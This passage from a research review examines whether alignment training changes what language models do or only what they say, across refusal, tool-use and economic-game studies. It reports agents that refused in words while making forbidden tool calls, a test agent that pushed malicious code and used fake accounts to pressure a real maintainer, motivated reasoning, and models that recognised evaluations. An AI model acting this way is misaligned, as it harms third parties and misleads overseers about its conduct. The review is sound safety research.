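The results may differ from those at Anthropic because of the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents worked much better when combined with chats that demonstrated the intended behavior, and OpenAI did not train its models on such chats. The two companies also used different documents, and one rewarded harmlessness while the other rewarded correct answers.

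Even small amounts of conflicting training can matter. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional world in which AI dispatchers assign ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents in which dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents in which dispatchers maximize profit. They then trained every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they later made the motives conflict, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

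The researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with choices that put profit above the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Its answers in conversation hardly changed. They still described the rules correctly and expressed a preference for following them over making a profit.

The 164 training examples consisted of choices, and they changed the charter model's choices much more than its stated view. By contrast, in the experiments with risky gambles, models trained on choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The charter model's stated view may not have changed because the model had been trained on an enormous amount of text about following rules. Anyone who assessed the model by talking to it would have missed the change in its choices, although it made those choices only in described scenarios.

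De la Fuente and Conmy found that later fine-tuning on harmless examples unrelated to the behavior could also remove the improvement from Li and colleagues' chats, while leaving the model's abilities intact. The improvement lasted better if the model had trained on documents as well as chats.

### Would comparisons by raters have the same effect?

Most of the improvements above came from supervised fine-tuning or training on documents. They show that training on language can change what agents do, but not that ordinary preference training does. Two results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that preference training may have trouble doing this.

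The company's chat-based alignment training had a small effect on the smaller Claude model. The researchers also used scores from the preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, to choose among the agent transcripts. Training on the selected examples worked even worse than training on those chosen by the AI judge, which had reduced misconduct to 15 percent. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at judging what behavior was appropriate in these situations. If they are right, reinforcement learning on the same scenarios with that model's scores might not have helped much either. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the judge had specific instructions to check for misconduct.

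Reinforcement learning with better feedback looks more promising. Kutasov and colleagues mention seeing similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations in which users made harmful requests. Although the model never needed the tools, reinforcement learning on these conversations reduced misconduct on the agent evaluations faster. The improvement was small but significant, and it might have come from the tools, the instructions or both, since they were changed together.

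The Google DeepMind team came closest to directly testing the claim about preference training. The team wrote single-turn chats in which Gemini gave difficult advice and showed the intended traits. Supervised fine-tuning on these chats improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four of the team's safety tests, two of which involved tool use. One of those two tested whether an agent would break rules under pressure to perform, and the other resembled the blackmail evaluation.

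The team then replaced supervised fine-tuning with a form of DPO. For each prompt, Gemini wrote one response with instructions to show the trait and another without them, and training favored the first. Ordinary DPO failed because it mostly made the second response less likely. Its loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log ratios, so making the second response a thousand times less likely lowers the loss as much as making the first a thousand times more likely. Bounded DPO, which limits this effect, worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning and sometimes slightly better.

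This is the best evidence here that comparisons of conversational text can improve what an agent does, if the similar results extend to the two tests with tool use. It suggests that the learning method matters less than which responses it favors. But the researchers decided in advance which response was better and built each pair to differ in the intended trait, whereas ordinary raters choose between whatever two responses a model produces. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the advice lowered misconduct from 19 percent to about 1 percent, but a rater who saw only the advice might have been happy with either version.

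## Whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls

Developers use preference training partly to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and raters can easily recognize a refusal. Refusals are therefore a good test of whether this training changes what models say more than what they do. A model that declines a request in chat might also decline to carry it out with tools, or it might have learned only to write the refusal.

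In an early study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful tasks to agents that operate a web browser. The agents often went ahead with harmful instructions that the underlying models refused as chatbots. When people had reworded the requests, the agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and the one based on o1-preview attempted 63. These figures combine the effects of the browser and the rewording, and both models are now old. Later studies have tried to measure the gap between chatbots and agents more precisely.

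### Refusing in words while making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026; not the similarly named study on eliciting preferences) checks each run for both refusals and forbidden tool calls. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools. Of the 17,420 usable results, 13,533 came from improper requests, such as requests for confidential records, and the rest came from legitimate ones.

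A program checked every tool call against fixed rules and the final message against a list of refusal phrases. This gave two ways to fail:

- In a "GAP" case, the model tried a forbidden call, but its final message refused the request and contained none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the tools' results.
- In a "LEAK" case, the model tried a forbidden call and its message revealed some of that data.

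In one GAP case, a model answered a pharmaceutical request by saying it had to follow data protection protocols. It also called one tool to query clinical data and another to export a document, both with forbidden settings.

The researchers tested three versions of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. All three told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The neutral version added nothing, the second told the model to check that each action was authorized, and the third encouraged it to call tools proactively. The table shows how often models made no forbidden call when given improper requests.

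| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Changing the wording of the prompt shifted these rates by anywhere from 21 points (Claude) to 57 points (GPT-5.2). DeepSeek did best when the prompt encouraged tool use, apparently because the model then called fewer tools of any kind.

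Even with safety instructions, the six models produced 219 GAP cases, about 5 percent of the improper requests in that condition. Every model produced some, and almost half came from the legal scenarios. With the same instructions, 1 percent of Claude's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 31 percent of DeepSeek's. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) came with one.

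### What counts as a contradiction

Tool calls happen before the final message, so some of these models may have looked at the data and then refused. For example, an assistant might open a patient's file, see what it contains and refuse to pass it on. The scoring treats this the same as exporting the file while claiming to refuse.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the problem but reply that the forbidden query is already a violation. That is a reasonable point about safety, since an assistant shouldn't open a file without authorization. It is less convincing as evidence that words and conduct conflict, because a model that looks and then declines may have decided only after looking. They also argue that exploration is unlikely to explain the 167 cases with only one forbidden call, since the model made the call and stopped. But a model that looked and then declined would behave the same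 way.

Leaks were also much more common than GAP cases. With safety instructions, they occurred in an average of 23 percent of runs on improper requests. In those runs the model failed in both what it said and what it did, so the typical failure was not a bad action hidden by a good answer.

Some examples are harder to explain as late decisions. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive data such as social security numbers with "[REDACTED]" in its messages but put the real values in its tool calls. In one run, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help get around security measures. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls, which did block the calls.

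Cartagena and Teixeira suggest, but don't show, that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training mostly affects the process that chooses words. Safety instructions increased the share of runs without forbidden calls in all six models, so written instructions affect the choice of tool calls too. Every run included tools, so the study can't show whether the same model would have refused in an ordinary chat. It also can't show whether training caused the gap, because it didn't compare models before and after preference training.

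### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, added the missing chat condition. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions. The model had no tools in the first version, tools and a normally worded request in the second, and tools and a more insistent request in the third. A program checked for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information. The researchers recorded the tool calls without executing them.

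Their main measure counts only requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call / all requests refused in chat

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools and a normally worded request, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so its divergence is 52 percent. A model can't improve this score just by refusing more often in chat.

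From the study's totals, we can also calculate the rate for requests that the model did not refuse in chat. Qwen made unsafe calls on 209 requests in total, which leaves 59 of the 95 it did not refuse, or 62 percent. The last column below gives this rate for all five models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
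| Mistral-7B | 43% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In every model, requests refused in chat were less likely to lead to an unsafe tool call. The rate was about half as high for Llama and Gemma, but the difference was small for Qwen. Part of this difference may come from the system prompt, which was the same for all three versions of a request. In a third of cases it included safety reminders, which could have both encouraged refusals and discouraged unsafe calls.

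Chat refusals are a poor basis for comparing models. Qwen and Command R refused fairly similar shares of requests in chat, but Qwen's divergence was five times as high. Command R's divergence was low in large part because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Even on harmless requests, it used tools only 40 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Llama. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

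More insistent requests raised divergence to 66 percent for Qwen and 35 percent for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models. Safety reminders had a more consistent effect. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they lowered divergence from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, from 37 to 11 percent for Llama, and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

Gemma produced some especially direct contradictions between its text and its tool calls. When a user asked it to "quietly" retrieve a patient's record without an access request, it refused on privacy grounds and asked for a patient number. In the same turn, it called the record tool with an invented number to request protected health information. In another case, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search of privileged legal files and wouldn't execute it, but the search was a valid tool call that a working system would have run.

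### Differences in wording

The matched requests differed in wording as well as in access to tools, so they don't isolate the effect of tools. The chat versions never mentioned tools, while the versions with tools told the model to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and add only the tools.

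A model may also refuse in chat because it has no tool for the task, such as retrieving a student's record. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cites harm, a lack of tools or both. Gupta and colleagues count any response that declines the request as a refusal. If some of their chat refusals were due to missing tools, the later tool calls in those cases don't show that a moral objection failed to carry over.

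### The refusal signal inside the models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction along which the two kinds of request differ. A new request's position along that direction is a single number, which we can call its refusal signal.

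In a made-up example with only two numbers per request, the average is (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The signal is then 0.6 times a request's first number plus 0.8 times its second, which is 7.8 for the average harmful request and 2.8 for the average harmless one. A harmful request with tools might be at (3, 4), which gives a signal of 5.0, about midway between those two values.

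The signal was significantly weaker with tools in every model except Llama. It also helped predict unsafe calls in all five models. The signal was weaker for a request that led to an unsafe call than for one that didn't in 76 to 86 percent of pairs, depending on the model.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value in the matching chat request and left the rest of the model's activity alone.

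| Model | Signal weaker with tools? | Unsafe calls that stopped after the reset | Share of remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 24% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 20% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | Yes | 34% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 90% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 13% | 96% |

In most models the reset prevented only a minority of unsafe calls. Gemma is the exception, but it made unsafe calls on only 13 percent of these prompts before the reset. In all five models, the reset prevented unsafe calls mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, and the calls that remained were still mostly unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than how safe its calls are.

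Strengthening the signal further had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, an increase large enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of tool calls on harmless requests. In Mistral, a smaller increase reduced unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use.

The reset may have repaired so little because refusal depends on more than one direction, or on other layers and positions in the text. The name "refusal signal" is also doubtful for some models, because removing the direction reduced refusals in chat for Command R, Mistral and Llama but increased them from 78 to 94 percent for Qwen and from 66 to 100 percent for Gemma. Gupta and colleagues link the weakened signal to shallow alignment, in which safety training changes little beyond the first words of a reply. Their measurements are compatible with that idea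 but don't include a comparison of the models before and after safety training.

### Training refusals in text and measuring calls

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) made a before-and-after comparison in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a web address and a tool to retrieve the page. One version of each request asked the model to use the page for a harmful task, and the other asked only for a summary.

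The models retrieved the page for 95 to 100 percent of the summaries. Every model already used the tool less often for harmful tasks, though some only slightly less, with rates ranging from 8 percent for Mistral-7B to 90 percent for Mistral-Nemo-12B. About a third of their calls on harmful tasks came with a written refusal.

The researchers then fine-tuned models to refuse the same harmful tasks in plain text. In three combinations of model and training method, this reduced unsafe tool calls without eliminating them, and it preserved normal tool use. Training on text alone had changed what the models did, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. But the effect depended on the model, the researchers ran each training only once, and they trained on refusals instead of comparisons between responses.

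Retrieving a page is also a mild action. The tool can't change anything, and about a quarter of the answers that followed its use were harmless. Not calling the tool didn't guarantee safety either. Mistral-7B rarely used it for harmful tasks, but when it made no call, it gave harmful answers from memory 64.5 percent of the time. Judged only by its tool calls, it would have appeared the safest of the seven models, but its overall rate of harmful answers was 67 percent.

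### An attack that the model judged harmful

The requests in these studies were harmful from the start. A model can also begin with a permitted task and reach a harmful action many steps later, as happened in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards that Anthropic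 applies to its generally released models.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code, using a simulator in place of the internet. Agents on long tasks often replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers edited the model's summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

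With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its rate of attack didn't fall, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a serious failure but a large improvement, and it shows that the model could act on an explicit prohibition even though its own stated judgment hadn't reduced its attacks.

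All of the seven models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

One explanation is that the models didn't consider the question until someone asked it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the alignment training of Mythos 5 may generalize better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't know enough about its training to test this. Their suggestion fits the coverage argument, and the same gap would also follow from the argument about raters. The gap is harder to explain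 if a single character governs both answers and actions.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model tested, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the model probably did it in order to complete the task. Because this reasoning brought what the model said closer to what it did, comparing the two would understate the problem.

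### Where the carry-over looks strong

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges in which a similar attack was possible but out of scope. The models differed widely in how often they tried to deliver malicious code and in their reasons when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
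| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate is evidence of carry-over only if the model held back because it objected to the attack itself. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if that had been easier. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are better examples of carry-over, because they usually objected to the attack itself and acted accordingly.

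These three models may also have behaved well because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought no one could be harmed, though the attack was still outside its instructions.

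Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in *Mind the GAP* are also fairly strong. Even when the prompt encouraged tool use, only 7 percent of its refusals came with a forbidden tool call. With the neutral prompt, Claude called no tools in 74 percent of runs on improper requests. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute its advantage mainly to this avoidance of tools, and point out that in runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11 to 24 percent of the time. But that comparison leaves out every run in which a model refused before calling a tool, which is often the right response to an improper request. Measuring how often Claude uses tools for similar but legitimate requests would show whether it was being careful or was just reluctant to use tools.

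## Whether models that profess generosity share more

Generosity is a different test from refusing harmful requests because it requires giving something up. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure what people say about generosity, and economists use games that pay out money to measure what people do. Researchers have now tried both methods on language models.

If preference training changes what models say more than what they do, tuned models should profess more generosity than base models but share about the same amount. Most studies provide a weaker test because they only check whether a finished model's description of itself predicts its choices.

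### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two standard questionnaires to six small base models and the tuned version of each. One covers the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, with different prompts and sampling settings.

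The researchers then used a regression to predict from the scores whether a model was base or tuned. The odds that a model was tuned rose by a factor of about 4.4 with each standard deviation increase in openness. For agreeableness the factor was 2.1, and for neuroticism it was 0.3. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. Tuned models' answers also varied less than base models' answers, by 40 percent on the Big Five and 45 percent on self-regulation.

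This compares what models say before and after training, although it combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The study tested conduct only in tuned models, the six small ones and six larger ones such as GPT-4o. It used a card game to measure risk-taking, and other tasks to measure stereotyping and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had models answer a moral dilemma, then showed them the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and checked whether they changed their answers.

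Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction psychologists find in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The share was higher for the largest models, at 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's was clearly above chance.

The researchers also told models to play an agreeable character. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply with all three prompt styles, but sycophancy changed significantly with only one of them. Telling models to play a self-controlled character raised their self-regulation scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

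Han and colleagues conclude that methods such as RLHF refine what models say without making their behavior match. Their results can't support that claim, because no base model did the behavioral tasks. Tuning might have changed behavior at least as much as it changed the questionnaire answers.

Human behavior is also a questionable standard for models. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, but a model that calls itself agreeable doesn't contradict itself by keeping its answer to a moral dilemma. Developers try to train sycophancy out of their models.

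Another weakness of the scores for individual models is that they depend on differences between repeated runs of the same model. For GPT-4o, they measure whether the model conforms more under the settings in which it happens to rate itself slightly more agreeable, whereas a study of people would compare more and less agreeable individuals. Tuning had already made the differences between runs small, so there was little variation in the questionnaire answers to predict behavior from.

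### Self-rated altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 models about generosity more directly. The models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. They also chose between serving oneself and serving others in 17 scenarios, three times each. In one scenario, a friend has $100 and can either keep it all or donate it all. In another, a friend can spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move.

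On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the models rated their altruism at 77.5 percent on average, but they chose the altruistic option only 65.6 percent of the time. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Self-rated altruism | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% |
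| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% |

Andric calls the difference of 11.9 points a "virtue signaling gap" and finds that 18 of the 24 models overrated themselves by more than five points. Models with higher self-ratings chose the altruistic option somewhat more often (correlation 0.36), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.66, which is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

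The choices were also a form of advice, because the prompt tried to discourage hedging by asking each model to advise a friend and answer with a single letter. Andric acknowledges that recommending altruism differs from practicing it. Several of the rated statements also concern advice, such as whether the model encourages users to do small favors, so the two measures are reasonably well matched. But advice is a stated value, so the gap is between two things the models say, not between what they say and what they do.

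### Problems of measurement

Even with better scenarios, subtracting one figure from the other would make little sense, because they are in different units. The 77.5 percent is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage as (5.65 − 1)/6 = 0.775.

The choice rate also depends on how demanding the scenarios are. If Andric had replaced two scenarios in which every model chose the selfish option with two in which every model chose the altruistic one, the rate would have risen by 2/17, or 11.8 percentage points. This would have nearly closed the gap without any change in the models.

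Donating all of one's $100 is a demanding choice, and when a pilot offered a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. One of the rated statements, by contrast, is about suggesting that users donate some of their spare money. A model that always favored giving away $30 could truthfully agree with that statement but would have no matching option in the scenario.

A correlation avoids the problem of units, but measurement error makes correlations smaller. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

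observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than error. Suppose it is 0.7 for the self-ratings and 0.6 for the choices. The observed correlation would then be the true one multiplied by about 0.65, the square root of 0.7 × 0.6, so a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.36. Correcting the confidence interval for this widens it to roughly −0.06 to 1.02. With those assumed reliabilities, Andric's data couldn't rule out either no correlation or a perfect one.

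Seventeen scenarios may well be too few for a reliable score. If 24 identical models each had a 65.6 percent chance of choosing altruistically in any scenario, and each repeated its answer all three times, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.656 × 0.344 / 17), or about 11.5 points. The real models' scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. This calculation overstates the role of chance, because nearly all models probably agree on some scenarios, but it shows that lasting differences between models may account for little of the spread.

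General attitudes also predict specific acts poorly in people. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts behavior well only if the question used to measure it matches the act and its target, setting and time. In a standard example, a 1979 study of married women by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, attitudes toward birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the women used the pill over the next two years, compared with 0.57 for attitudes toward using the pill in those two years. By that standard, a questionnaire about agreeableness should predict little about how a model plays a card game.

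These objections weaken the evidence for a gap, but they don't show that models act on what they profess. They also matter much less when researchers use the same measure before and after training, because the scenarios are equally demanding both times.

### Studies in which the actions are also text

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) draws on research into the gap between people's values and their actions. Its framework, ValueActionLens, covers 56 values in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. A model first indicates how far it agrees with a value, then chooses between two first-person descriptions of behavior, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it.

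The seven models' two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 comparisons. The study puts more weight on an "alignment rate" that looks far worse, at about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. This is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × values rejected both times / (2 × values rejected both times + conflicts)

The score leaves out every case in which a model endorsed a value both times, and 70 to 80 percent of all answers were endorsements. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers conflicted 1,421 times. If it rejected a value both times in only 155 cases, its score would be 310/1,731, or 0.18, even though its answers matched in 81 percent of comparisons. Some of those matches are due to chance, since two unrelated answers that are each "agree" three quarters of the time would match in 62.5 percent of cases. The models were more consistent than chance, but far from fully consistent.

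Some conflicts may come from the descriptions. In one example about work in India, a model rejected the value "social power" but chose the description of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A person can do all of that without wanting to dominate anyone.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write advice instead of choosing between two options. In their framework, VALDI, a model reads someone's dilemma and says which of ten values it would encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It then writes advice, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning, and another model judges which values the advice promotes. A score of 1 in the table would mean that the advice matched the stated values perfectly.

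| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models. But the scores are low partly because of the method. If a model says it would encourage three values and its advice discusses only one of them, the other two count as mismatches. The judging model also agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), and its errors lower the scores further.

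Both frameworks classify the second answer as an action, but like the Words and Deeds test, they compare two kinds of stated value. They also make this comparison only in finished models.

### Base and tuned models in the same games

Economic games come closer to measuring what models do. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a pool, which grows and is then divided equally among everyone. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models on this game and six others. For each family, it compared the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after further training. That further training was DPO in four families, RLHF in two and another form of reinforcement learning in a mathematics model.

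Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table shows how often they made the cooperative choice in five of the games, averaged over four levels of cost or reward.

| Cooperative choice | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Pay to benefit the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
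| Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer for a task that benefits everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough participants | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Training made the models behave much less cooperatively, and most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. In Han and colleagues' study, tuned models described themselves as more agreeable than base models did. If both results hold for the same models, training made them claim to be more agreeable while acting less cooperatively. Both studies include the base model Mistral-7B, but with different tuned versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

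It is also unclear whether the base models were generous to begin with. In the donation game (the second row), they gave 54 percent of the time whether the other players together gained 2.4 times or only 1.1 times what the giver lost, which is close to what random choice would produce. They weren't choosing at random in every game, since they joined the project 87 percent of the time, but that rate also hardly changed with the reward. Tuning may have taught the models to play for points more than it made them selfish. The prompts set long-run points as the goal, so a model that follows instructions better might contribute less, although a group that keeps cooperating earns more.

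Comparing the last two columns is more useful for judging preference training, because both versions had already learned to follow the prompt during supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues compared these versions in repeated play and in single decisions, where the prompt mentioned no past or future rounds.

| Game | Effect of further training on a single decision | Effect in repeated play |
|---|---|---|
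| Public goods | +8.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Donation | −1.7 points | −4.2 points |
| Shared resource | +3.5 points | −7.1 points |
| Volunteer | +2.7 points | −7.3 points |
| Joint project | +1.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Trust | −3.9 points | +0.2 points |

A single decision of this kind is closer to a stated value than to conduct, because no other player responds to it. In repeated play, each choice affects what the other players see and do next. In the first, third and fourth rows, the last stage of training made models look more generous in single decisions but equally or less generous in repeated play.

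This is close to what the claim about preference training predicts, but the evidence is weak. The effect on repeated public goods play varied greatly across the seven families, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The volunteer game was the only one in which all seven shifted in the same direction between single decisions and repeated play. The gain of 8.6 points in single public goods decisions is fairly consistent across families, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 15 points. But it is the largest gain among the games, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

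The difference between single and repeated play may come from how models react to each other. When players could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 point in base models, 8 in models with supervised fine-tuning and 11 in models trained further. If a model contributes less after a partner has held back, the partner may respond by contributing less too. Small differences in how readily models resume cooperating can grow into large ones over 200 rounds, and a questionnaire about generosity is unlikely to detect them.

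Tests of how well models predict people's choices show a similar divide. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons on games with several rounds. On one-shot games, tuned models predicted better about four times as often as base models did, and they also predicted the first round of longer games better. Shapira and colleagues think that tuning teaches models to expect the behavior that people approve of. Predicting other people's choices isn't the same as making one's own, but here too the approved behavior matches first moves better than later ones.

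### A change in professed trust

*Coopshift* measured what models did but didn't ask them what they valued. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) measured both. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about people who use AI chatbots. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The copies then answered a trust questionnaire and played a trust game, in which a player sends part of $10 to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return some of it.

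The copy that had read about exploitative users professed less trust in people in general and sent less money to unfamiliar people than the copy that had read about helpful users. Its caution was specific to people. After seeing a record of ten exchanges with poor returns, it sent an average of $0.08 when a person decided the return but $7.19 when a random device with the same record did.

So far, what the models said and what they did changed together. But when the models had no record to go on, both copies sent more money than the original Qwen, including the copy with the low trust score. The questionnaire scores would have ranked the two copies correctly, but would not have shown that both had become more generous with money.

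The results for a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, fit the questionnaire answers better. The original sent an unfamiliar person $2.30, the copy trained on helpful users sent $3.40, and the copy trained on exploitative users sent $1.10. But the copy trained on exploitative users expected slightly more back if it sent the full $10 ($13.20, against $12.60 for the copy trained on helpful users), although it actually sent only about a third as much. All this training used documents, so the results show what can happen when training changes stated beliefs, not what preference training does.

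### Giving and reasoning

In the dictator game, the simplest measure of generosity, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People give away about 28 percent on average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* that the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B gives 46.4 percent. They didn't test the base model, so we can't tell whether tuning made the model more generous. An even split is also an obvious answer for any model trained on text about fairness.

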